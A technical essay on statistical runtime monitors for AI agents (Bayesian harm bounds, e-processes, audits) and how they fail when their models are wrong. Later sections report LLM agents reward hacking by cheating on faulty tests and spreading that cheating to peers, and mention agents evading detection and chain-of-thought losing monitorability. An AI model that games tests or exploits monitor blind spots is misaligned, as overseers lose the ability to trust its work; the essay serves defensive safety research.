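Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions when it blocked only actions with a probability of harm above 0.1. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a probability of exactly 0.1, causes an explosion in 93% of episodes. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be lower for longer runs. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the average risk per step has to be below about 0.00001.

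### What if the truth is not in the set?

Both methods assume that the set of models contains the true one, a condition called realizability. The exploding bandit always meets this condition because the hidden list is one of the 1,024 theories, but the true model of an AI agent may not be in the monitor's set.

A range of models sometimes helps even when this condition fails. In the running example, the broken tool's firing rate of 0.5 lies outside both ranges, but the monitor still correctly reports ignorance because 0.5 falls in the gap between them. In long runs, the monitor's belief range tends to cover almost everything from 0 to 1 if the true rate is between about 0.45 and 0.55. But if an obedient agent triggers the indicator 60% of the time, both ends of the belief range approach 1. The belief range is then narrow and wrong, so a narrow belief range isn't evidence that the set of models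 contains the truth.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* tests this problem by hiding some of the system's variables from the learning method, so that the true model is no longer in the set. In the snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor then underestimated the risk on some sequences, though less often than the ordinary hidden Markov model did. At some thresholds, it also missed more dangerous cases than the ideal monitor. In the other systems where learning worked, hiding variables made the estimates less accurate but did not cause significant underestimates.

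The Bayesian harm bound is more fragile. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations, in which the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Any other theory the guardrail picks has a lower posterior but at least as high a product, so it gives a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

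If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the closest wrong one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point this out, but they don't extend the harm bound to this case. The argument behind the bound then proves only that the guardrail's estimate of harm is at least as high as the closest theory's. That theory is closest in how it predicts the observations, so its estimate of harm can still be far off.

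Suppose an agent misreads its instructions and deletes the log files it should archive. Its indicator fires on 45% of steps, and each step has a 5% chance of causing harm. The guardrail has only two theories. Under W, the indicator fires on 40% of steps and each step has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Under O, those figures are 60% and 30%. At first both theories are plausible, so the guardrail's estimate is 30%, safely above the true 5%. But W's firing rate is closer to the true one, so with α = 0.01 the guardrail drops O after about 113 steps on average. Its estimate then falls to 0.1%, a fiftieth of the true chance. Reducing α to one in a million only delays this until about step 340.

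In the broken-tool example, which theory the guardrail drops depends on chance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a version of this example, the fair-coin paradox, to show that their result requires the set of theories to include the true one.

The harm bound still holds if some theory that stays plausible overestimates the harm. Designers could ensure this by giving each theory a pessimistic copy that predicts the same observations but more harm. The data can't distinguish the two, so a small enough α keeps both for the whole run. This would protect the overseer from the agent that misreads its instructions, but the harm estimate could never fall below the pessimistic copy's figure, even for a perfectly obedient agent.

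### LawZero's predictor

Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it began with $40 million from philanthropic backers and aims to build an honest AI that can serve as a guardrail for other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory for such a system.

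The predictor is an AI model that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate established facts from people's claims, so that it learns to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people say. It is "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail uses the predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

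This approach still assumes realizability, but the assumption is easier to accept here than for a list of two states, because the set includes every causal model that a computer program can express. The prior favours shorter programs, but with a set this large, any particular theory has a tiny prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program, a true theory that needs 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The earlier harm bound would then require an even smaller α, and the guardrail would have to keep almost every theory. The new guardrail avoids this by using the posterior's overall probability of harm, but it loses the protection that came from using the most cautious theory.

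The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose guarded answers would add more than an acceptable amount of risk. This probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot's guardrail must make 10,000 wrong judgements in the same direction. If each had an independent chance of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 mistakes, the probability would be closer to 1%.

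The theorem doesn't repair the harm bound, because it measures danger under the posterior rather than in the real world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that it doesn't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. They must also assume that the guardrail keeps a deployment's total risk acceptable when it uses the exact posterior. Checking each answer separately isn't enough to ensure this, because if 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.009 and the effects added up, the total increase would be 9.

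The theory helps with a different problem, in which a monitor reports probabilities that differ from what its evidence supports. This matters when the monitor is itself a language model, but a monitor that reports its probabilities honestly can still be wrong if it has the wrong theories.

### The cost of caution

A monitor that acts on the highest estimate of harm from a set of models will sometimes stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and the researchers have not established a limit on how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the monitor evidence against such theories.

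Designers could also narrow the set with better data. If labelled runs showed that agents that follow their instructions trigger the indicator between 38% and 42% of the time, the monitor could clear most such agents faster. But a narrower set is more likely to exclude the true rate, and the labelled runs may not include projects as badly organised as the one that misleads the monitor.

It may be better to attach a different response to each end of the range. If only the upper value is high, some models indicate misconduct and others don't, so the overseer could ask for a review or gather a different kind of evidence, such as the agent's permission records. If the lower value is also high, every model in the set indicates misconduct, and the overseer could stop the agent. After 200 firings in 400 steps, the overseer would send the agent with the broken tool for review instead of stopping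 it, and the reviewer would probably find the fault.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is safe, and note that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. For example, abruptly stopping a coding agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data fragmented. The overseer then needs a safe way to pause the agent, and has to account for the harm a pause could do when setting the threshold.

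## How can a monitor detect that its own model is wrong?

A monitor that keeps a range of models has to test each one separately against the data to find out whether any of them is right. Comparing the models only with each other doesn't show whether the true one is among them.

In the run of 1,000 steps where the agent with the broken tool triggered the indicator 520 times, Bayes' rule gave O about 11 million times the probability of W. But the count fits neither state. An agent in O should trigger the indicator about 600 times, with a standard deviation of 15, so 520 is more than five standard deviations too low. An agent in W should trigger it about 400 times, so 520 is nearly eight standard deviations too high.

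This check is sound if the monitor makes it once, at a step the designers chose in advance. But a runtime monitor checks after every step, so it is more likely to be misled by chance at some point. An ordinary p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

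### Betting against a state

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a monitor can check as often as needed. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against W at every step, at odds that are fair if W is true. Suppose the firing rate is 0.4 under W, but the gambler suspects it is 0.5. The best bet then multiplies the money by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 after a firing and by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 after a silence. Under W, the average multiplier is 0.4 × (0.5/0.4) + 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) = 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit, and a hundredfold gain is strong evidence against W.

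Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian harm bound, limits how often such a gain happens by luck:

1. Suppose W is true, and the gambler stops on reaching 100 units, or after n steps if that comes first.
2. Every bet is fair, so the gambler has 1 unit on average when stopping.
3. The money is never negative. If the chance of reaching 100 is p, the average is at least 100 × p, so p is at most 1/100.
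4. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is also at most 1/100.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality (step 3) that covers all times at once. A monitor that rejects W when the gambler reaches 100 will wrongly reject it in at most 1% of runs, however long they last. For short runs, the rule is stricter than necessary. In the example, the gambler reaches 100 within 226 steps in only about 0.55% of runs with an agent in W. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how designers can lower the threshold if they know the maximum length of a run.

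If the real rate is 0.5, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by an average of about 0.02 per step, which is the divergence of W from the truth. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the gambler needs an average of about 226 steps to reach 100. A second gambler who bets against O gains at the same rate. In the run with 520 firings, the first gambler finishes with about 2.4 trillion units and the second with about 220,000.

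When both gamblers have passed 100, the monitor should conclude that its list of states is wrong. If the list were right and the state fixed, either W or O would be true, and the gambler betting against the true state would have at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. The chance of wrongly rejecting the list is therefore at most 1%.

The time this takes depends on the hypothesis and on the bet:

| Real firing rate | Hypothesis under test | Rate the gambler bets on | Average gain in the logarithm per step | Average steps to reach 100 |
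|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | W, exactly 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.0204 | 226 |
| 0.50 | W, anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 916 |
| 0.55 | O, exactly 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.0051 | 895 |
| 0.55 | O, exactly 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | over 33,000 |

In the second row, the gambler uses odds that are fair at 0.45, the end of the range nearest to 0.5. At lower rates in the range the gambler loses money, so the false-alarm guarantee holds for the whole range, but the evidence builds four times more slowly.

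The last two rows describe the obedient agent in the badly organised project. With this agent, a fixed-state monitor's belief in O passes 0.9 after about 54 steps on average, long before the test can reject O. Testing the model therefore can't replace the remedies that limit false certainty early in a run.

The last row also shows how much a poor guess about the real rate can delay detection. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) addresses the same problem in repeated games. Its method tests whether the players are still in equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The size of a departure isn't known in advance, so the method spreads the stake over bets on departures of every size. In the running example, a gambler could split the stake equally among ten firing rates. If one of them is right, splitting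 divides the winnings by at most ten, which raises the average in the third row from 895 steps to about 1,340.

Gauthier and colleagues also run a separate test for each way a player could depart from equilibrium, and raise an alarm if any test succeeds. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely, so they multiply the threshold by the number of tests. A monitor that looked for 20 kinds of departure would need a threshold of 2,000 instead of 100. Rejecting the list {W, O} needs no such correction, because both tests have to succeed.

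Short runs rarely contain enough evidence to reject a model, but designers can pool evidence across runs. Suppose a broken tool affects every run in a batch of ten-step runs, while the model gives each run an equal probability of being in W or O. Betting against those probabilities run by run takes about 170 runs on average to reach 100.

### Testing a filter's predictions

If an agent moves from state W to state O halfway through a run, the data may rule out both "W throughout" and "O throughout", even though both states are on the monitor's list. A monitor that allows for such changes should test its filter's predictions instead of testing each state as if it lasted the whole run.

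A filter's innovation is the difference between an observation and the filter's prediction of it. If a Kalman filter's model is right, its innovations average zero, have the variance P′ + R that the filter calculates, and are uncorrelated with one another. A standard test squares each innovation, divides it by the calculated variance and checks whether the results average about 1. In the earlier example of an overconfident filter, a jump of 10 in the hidden quantity produces a value of about 100, so the test reveals a problem that doesn't show up in the filter's stated uncertainty.

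Checking only the average innovation would miss the broken tool. Suppose the two-state monitor assumes a switching probability of 0.01. Its predicted firing rate wanders between 0.4 and 0.6, and its errors average zero, but it predicts too many firings when its belief in O is high and too few when that belief is low. A gambler can exploit this pattern by always betting on a rate of 0.5 at odds set by the filter's latest prediction, and the gambler's wealth reaches 100 after roughly 800 steps. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends the same general approach for deployed models, for example to test whether a classifier's predictions are calibrated.

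Innovations can also help a filter choose a better model. *Cognitive Flexibility as a Latent Structural Operator for Bayesian State Estimation* (Nuchkrua, Boonto and Liu, 2026) describes a method that scores several model structures by how well each predicts new observations, and switches when another structure does better. If the original structure is right, the method behaves like an ordinary Bayesian filter. But it can only choose from structures the designers listed in advance, so a monitor would still need to test whether the best one is good enough.

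### Inferring how well a behavioural model fits

Roboticists faced a similar problem when robots had to predict where people would walk. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a larger β makes a person more likely to take the best action for their goal. They treated β as a measure of how well the robot's model explained the person, and inferred it from each new movement:

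1. Start with a belief over about ten possible values of β.
2. After each movement, use Bayes' rule to favour the values that made it most likely.
3. Let the belief drift slowly back toward uniform, so that old movements count for less.
4. Average the predictions over the belief. If β is probably low, the predictions spread over a wide area and the robot keeps further away.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When the robot knew the person's goal and there were no obstacles, inferring β worked about as well as fixing it at a high or low value. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its destination sooner than robots with a fixed β. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to one that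 was missing from the robot's list. The robot kept a similar distance from people with every method, but inferring β saved several seconds.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to robots that learn what a person wants. They object that earlier methods looked for the right hypothesis without checking whether any was right. In one example, a person pushed a robot arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model included only the cup's distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned a false preference about distance and moved erratically. With an inferred β, it detected that its model explained the pushes badly and changed its beliefs much less.

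This method would help with the broken tool. If β is 0, the firing rate is 0.5 under both W and O, so the indicator gives no evidence about which state is true. Suppose the monitor starts with equal belief in β = 0 and β = 1. After 520 firings in 1,000 steps, the monitor is almost certain that β is 0, and its belief in O stays at 0.5.

The obedient agent in the badly organised project would still mislead the monitor. With β = 0.5, the firing rate under O is 0.55, which is exactly the rate this agent produces. A monitor that considers this value would conclude that the agent is in O but acts somewhat erratically. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong list of goals can pass for noise in a person's behaviour. They expect this problem to get worse as the list grows more flexible, and say that only much more varied input can solve it.

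*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the method faster, inferring β and the goal together and predicting the movements of several people 125 times a second, but the designers still supply a fixed list of possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier methods for sharing control between a person and a robot also assume that the true goal is on the robot's list, and it treats working out the likely goals for each situation as part of the problem.

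### Learning the test from past runs

Setting the gambler's bets requires a firing rate for each hypothesis, and a language-model monitor that outputs scores has no such rates. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) learns the bets from labelled runs instead. It works with any verifier, a model that scores each step by how likely the agent is to succeed. It tests the hypothesis that the final answer will be correct.

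1. Collect runs with the verifier's scores and a label for whether the final answer was correct, and split them into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. This ratio replaces the gambler's money.
3. In the second part, find the highest ratio that each successful run ever reaches.
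4. Choose a threshold that only a small share of successful runs exceed, with a margin for the limited number of runs.
5. Stop a new run when its ratio passes the threshold.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because a classifier only estimates the ratios. If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would supply the threshold, but in the experiments a threshold based on it caused too many false alarms on four of six datasets. With the method's default settings, limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs in the second part, and limiting them to 1% requires at least 765.

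The researchers tested three agents on mathematics and question answering. On one question-answering dataset, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs:

| Method | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own scores | 84% | 60% |
| Learned ratio, Ville threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's own scores, threshold from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

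Of the methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator stopped the most failed runs. On a mathematics dataset, stopping runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Calibrating the verifier would not have achieved this. In an example from the paper, a calibrated verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of all successes.

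E-valuator detects runs that will probably fail, which is different from detecting that the monitor's model is wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using it for unsafe behaviour too, but their experiments don't test this. The false-alarm guarantee depends only on the successful runs, so it holds even if future failures look nothing like the earlier failed runs, but E-valuator may miss those unfamiliar failures.

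### Checking whether new cases resemble old ones

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test whether a deployed model's new cases come from the same process as its old ones. They begin with a set of calibration cases whose outcomes they know:

1. Give each new case a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the true outcome.
2. Compare it with the calibration cases. With 99 of them, a new case that is stranger than all but four gets a p-value of about 0.05.
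3. Bet on the p-values. If nothing has changed, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet that low values are too common multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which is 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05 and 0.6 for one of 0.9.
4. Raise the alarm when the money reaches 100, which happens by chance at most 1% of the time.

In this method, the gambler's money is a conformal test martingale. The basic version raises an alarm after any lasting change, even a harmless one. WATCH gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, so it can adjust to a mild change in the mix of tasks. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the weighted martingale does, the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, as they might after an update to a coding agent.

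On three datasets, the weighted method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect a harmful change. A method that tracks the model's error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803. The unweighted version was about as fast as the weighted one, so the weights mainly prevent unnecessary alarms.

The tests used tabular data and images. The theory lets a new observation depend on earlier ones but not on their order. An agent's steps would violate this condition, since a coding agent, for example, has to find a file before it can edit it. Prinster and colleagues left the condition out of early versions of the paper and added it after finding a counterexample. Designers could treat each complete run as one observation, but detection would then take more than a hundred runs if the delays were similar to those in the tests.

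### What the guarantees require

Every false-alarm guarantee depends on the tested hypothesis describing normal behaviour correctly, or on the calibration runs representing it. Correlated readings can break the simplest guarantee. If each decision by the agent produces three identical readings, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.95 or 0.58 per decision. The average multiplier under W is 1.13, so the bets are no longer fair. In a long enough run, the gambler's money reaches 100 for about one in five agents that really are in W, instead of at most one in a hundred. Betting only once per decision restores the guarantee.

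Calibration runs can also go out of date. E-valuator assumes that new successful runs come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set, so it needs new calibration runs when the agent or verifier is updated or the kind of task changes. A test can also correctly reject W's firing rate for an innocent agent, such as the obedient one in the badly organised project.

### When the true labels arrive late or never

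WATCH and E-valuator learn from cases with known outcomes. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is easy to label, but misconduct may be discovered months later or never.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies this delay in fraud detection, where a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains. Solozobov simulated changes in a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. Indirect signals, such as shifts in the inputs and in the model's scores, revealed every change that affected the inputs but none that affected only the link between inputs and fraud, which no method can detect from the inputs alone.

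The agent that notices the logging and then touches only the files it was given creates the same problem, because no test of the indicator can expose it. Someone has to examine the agent's work by other means.

Reviewing only the runs that the monitor flags reveals its false alarms but none of its misses. Designers can estimate the misses by fully auditing a random sample of the runs it cleared. Within that group, the selection must not depend on anything the agent could predict or the monitor reported. If reviewers audit 200 cleared runs and find no misconduct, the designers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of cleared runs contain misconduct, provided the reviewers would have recognised it.

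An e-process can also use audit results. Suppose the designers want to test whether misconduct occurs in at most 1% of cleared runs, and the real figure is 3%. A suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by 3 when an audit finds misconduct and by 0.98 when it doesn't. The money grows 100-fold after about 350 audits on average. If reviewers audit one cleared run in 50, this takes about 17,500 cleared runs.

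Targeted audits can find a weakness much sooner. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor choose each test case based on the previous results, and sometimes reach a statistically sound conclusion after only 20 cases. Their method tests whether the system performs badly on some group of cases, but it can't estimate the average failure rate. Passing also proves little if the auditor was bad at finding failures. Designers therefore need random audits to measure the miss rate, and targeted audits to test cases that the model may handle badly, such as runs with broken tools.

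Audits also have to continue after deployment, because no finite safety assessment can rule out an adversary that adapts to it, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

### After a test rejects the model

Once a test has rejected both W and O, the monitor should stop reporting its belief in O as a probability. It could instead report that no listed state fits and give the evidence against each. If an overseer's software needs a number, using the prior is safer than using the last posterior. This follows Bobu and colleagues' rule of leaving the belief alone when the model can't explain the data.

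The rejection of the monitor's model is a reason to investigate the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has done anything wrong. The overseer can limit the agent's permissions or pause it at a safe point while someone reviews the run. Rules that don't rely on the model, such as reporting every attempt to switch off logging, should stay active.

A large deployment will also produce false rejections. If 10,000 obedient runs a day fit the model perfectly, a threshold of 100 could still reject the model in up to 100 of them on average. A threshold of 10,000 reduces this to at most one a day, but raises the average time the gambler needs to reject the model when the tool is broken from 226 steps to 451.

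The reviewer then has to find out which part of the model failed. If the data are inconsistent with both "W throughout" and "O throughout" but the switching filter still predicts well, the agent may have changed state partway through. As with the slow filter, running a trusted agent on the same task can help the reviewer tell whether the task or its tools are responsible.

Suppose the reviewer finds the broken tool, and the designers add a third state with a firing rate of 0.5. They chose this rate because it fits the run that exposed the problem, so the same run can't test the new list of states. The gamblers, including one who bets against the new state, should start again with 1 unit each on new runs.

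## How do these monitors perform on language-model agents?

Few published studies have tested belief-tracking monitors on language models, and their results are mixed. The monitors they tested predict whether a run will succeed or become unsafe, which is easier to check than what the agent intends. Agent studies from 2026 also show that several of the usual modelling assumptions can be badly wrong.

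### Predicting whether reasoning will succeed

The two-state filter that Song and colleagues built for mathematical reasoning has been tested in the most detail. As a language model writes out its reasoning, the filter estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. A program can check the answer afterwards, so the researchers could compare the filter's estimates with the actual results.

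The simplest evidence the filter can use is a numerical score for the reasoning so far, such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. It can also use phrases like "wait" or "double-check", and patterns in the model's activations. The researchers estimated how common each piece of evidence is in successful and unsuccessful runs, then tested the filter on questions they had not used to fit it.

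The table shows how the filter changed the results on nine combinations of model and problem set. The Brier column compares the filter with a moving average of the same scores, and a negative number is an improvement. The AUROC columns compare it with the best of several simple methods, and a positive number is an improvement.

| Problems | Brier score, scores only | AUROC, scores only | AUROC, best other evidence |
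|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 | −0.026 | −0.004 | +0.136 |
| MATH-500, level 2 | −0.041 | −0.015 | +0.075 |
| MATH-500, level 4 | −0.120 | −0.020 | +0.104 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.077 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad), DeepSeek model | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.054 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad), Qwen3 model | −0.133 | −0.065 | +0.074 |
| AIME 2025 (school competition) | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 |
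| MATH-500, level 5, Qwen3 model | −0.123 | −0.024 | −0.021 |

When the filter used only the scores, it improved the Brier score in all nine settings but ranked runs worse than the best simple method in eight of them. Adding other evidence improved the ranking in seven settings. It did not help in the other two, where simple methods that used the scores and the length of the reasoning already ranked runs at least as well.

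These comparisons are fairly favorable to the filter, because the last column reports whichever kind of evidence worked best and a moving average is easy to beat on the Brier score. A stricter comparison is with the latest score alone, after calibration. The filter was clearly better than that in two settings, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short in several others.

They also tested whether accumulating evidence helps by comparing the filter with a version that used only the final step's evidence. Accumulation raised AUROC in six of eight comparisons, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of them. The filter did not consistently beat an ordinary classifier given summaries of the same evidence. It led by 0.069 on the hardest MATH-500 problems, but on the olympiad problems one fixed version of the filter trailed the classifier by 0.102 with one model and 0.084 with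 the other, although the second gap could be due to chance. A designer with labelled runs should probably try a classifier before building a filter.

A runtime monitor also needs to be accurate early in a run. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the filter's AUROC was 0.50 after 5% of the reasoning, which is no better than guessing. It rose to 0.59 after 25%, 0.73 after 75% and 0.79 at the end. On the olympiad problems, stopping the runs flagged as likely to fail would have saved about half the computation spent on wrong answers, but it would also have stopped 45–51% of the runs that would have reached correct ones.

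By default, Song and colleagues fit the filter to data in which every step of a run is labeled with the run's final outcome, as if reliability never changed during the run, but the filter itself lets reliability change. This mismatch is in addition to the overlap between successive observations. The filter doesn't reduce the weight of the overlapping observations, so these results don't show whether a power posterior would have helped.

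### Predicting unsafe states

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that predicts whether an agent will reach an unsafe state. It has no hidden state. The designers choose a few yes-or-no facts that the monitor can observe, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of facts is a state. The monitor then works as follows:

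1. Record runs of the agent and count how often it moves from each state to each other state.
2. Turn the counts into probabilities, after adding 1 to the count for every move that is physically possible.
3. During a new run, calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
4. Intervene if that probability is below a threshold.

Adding 1 to each count prevents the model from treating a move as impossible because nobody has seen it, but it can also cause false alarms. Suppose the agent has passed through a state 30 times without becoming unsafe, and one of the four possible next states is unsafe. The model gives that move a probability of 1/34. If a run passes through the same state 20 times, the predicted chance of entering the unsafe state is 45%. The true chance could be zero, but 30 visits are too few to rule out a risk of nearly 10% per visit.

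Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned the probabilities from 30 recorded runs per task. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs avoided | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
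| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completions by the same proportion. At every threshold, the monitor reduced unsafe runs by a larger proportion than completions, though only slightly larger at 0.9. The best compromise was to add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue. This works for a careless agent, but a warning could help a deliberately disobedient agent avoid detection.

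Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving system that isn't based on a language model. The monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.3, but at 0.3 the warning in one scenario came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

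The method has a statistical guarantee that the estimated probability is close to the true one, but 30 runs are too few for it to apply. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also point out that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of the facts that define the monitor's states. For a coding agent, these facts might be "the tests pass" and "a test file has changed". The monitor would then put an agent that deleted a test at the user's request in the same state as one that deleted it to hide a failure, and predict the same future for both.

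Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes learning a model of the agent while it works. Developers define the states and actions, and the monitor updates its probabilities after each action. It can then calculate, for example, the highest achievable probability of success. Koohestani connected the monitor to a software-repair agent to show that the approach is feasible, but reports no test of its accuracy.

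The highest achievable probability assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Learning from the run itself is also risky, because a monitor that keeps updating its model may come to treat an agent's gradual drift from its instructions as normal. Keeping a fixed copy of the original model for comparison would make the drift easier to detect.

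None of these monitors infers intent, and neither does E-valuator, which stops runs that will probably fail. Predicting failure doesn't show whether an agent is dishonest, because honest agents can also fail and a dishonest agent can succeed by cheating.

### Agents that influence each other

A monitor that follows several agents usually treats them as independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. To stay honest, an agent had to hand in a working solution and accept one failed test, or point out that the test itself was wrong. A monitor that predicted success from the test results would therefore have rated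 agents that cheated above honest ones.

In one experiment, Vaid placed cheats in a shared record of teammates' work and labelled them as accepted. The last column of the table expresses the effect of the first cheat as a number of firings of the running example's indicator.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Equivalent number of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
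| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 8.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 10.2 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 4.7 |

A monitor with the information that gpt-4.1 has just read an accepted cheat should therefore raise its log-odds of O before the agent acts, by as much as it would after ten firings in a row. The size of the change depends on the language model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

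In another experiment, cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would reduce the spread.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

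Dependence between runs affects audits as well as beliefs. A clean audit of 200 runs puts the rate of misconduct below about 1.5% only if the runs are independent. If they instead come from 20 teams of ten, and in each team either everyone cheats or nobody does, the reviewers have only 20 independent observations and the limit rises to about 14%. Real teams would probably fall between these extremes.

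Designers could use Vaid's findings by making the assumed chance of switching from W to O depend on what the agent has read. They would also have to decide how long to assume the effect lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

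These numbers may not apply to ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Small changes in wording also affected how often agents cheated. Of agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions.

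### Reasoning that stops revealing behaviour

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought relies on a stable link between what the agent writes and what it does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that ordinary training can weaken this link, even if nobody trains the model to hide its reasoning.

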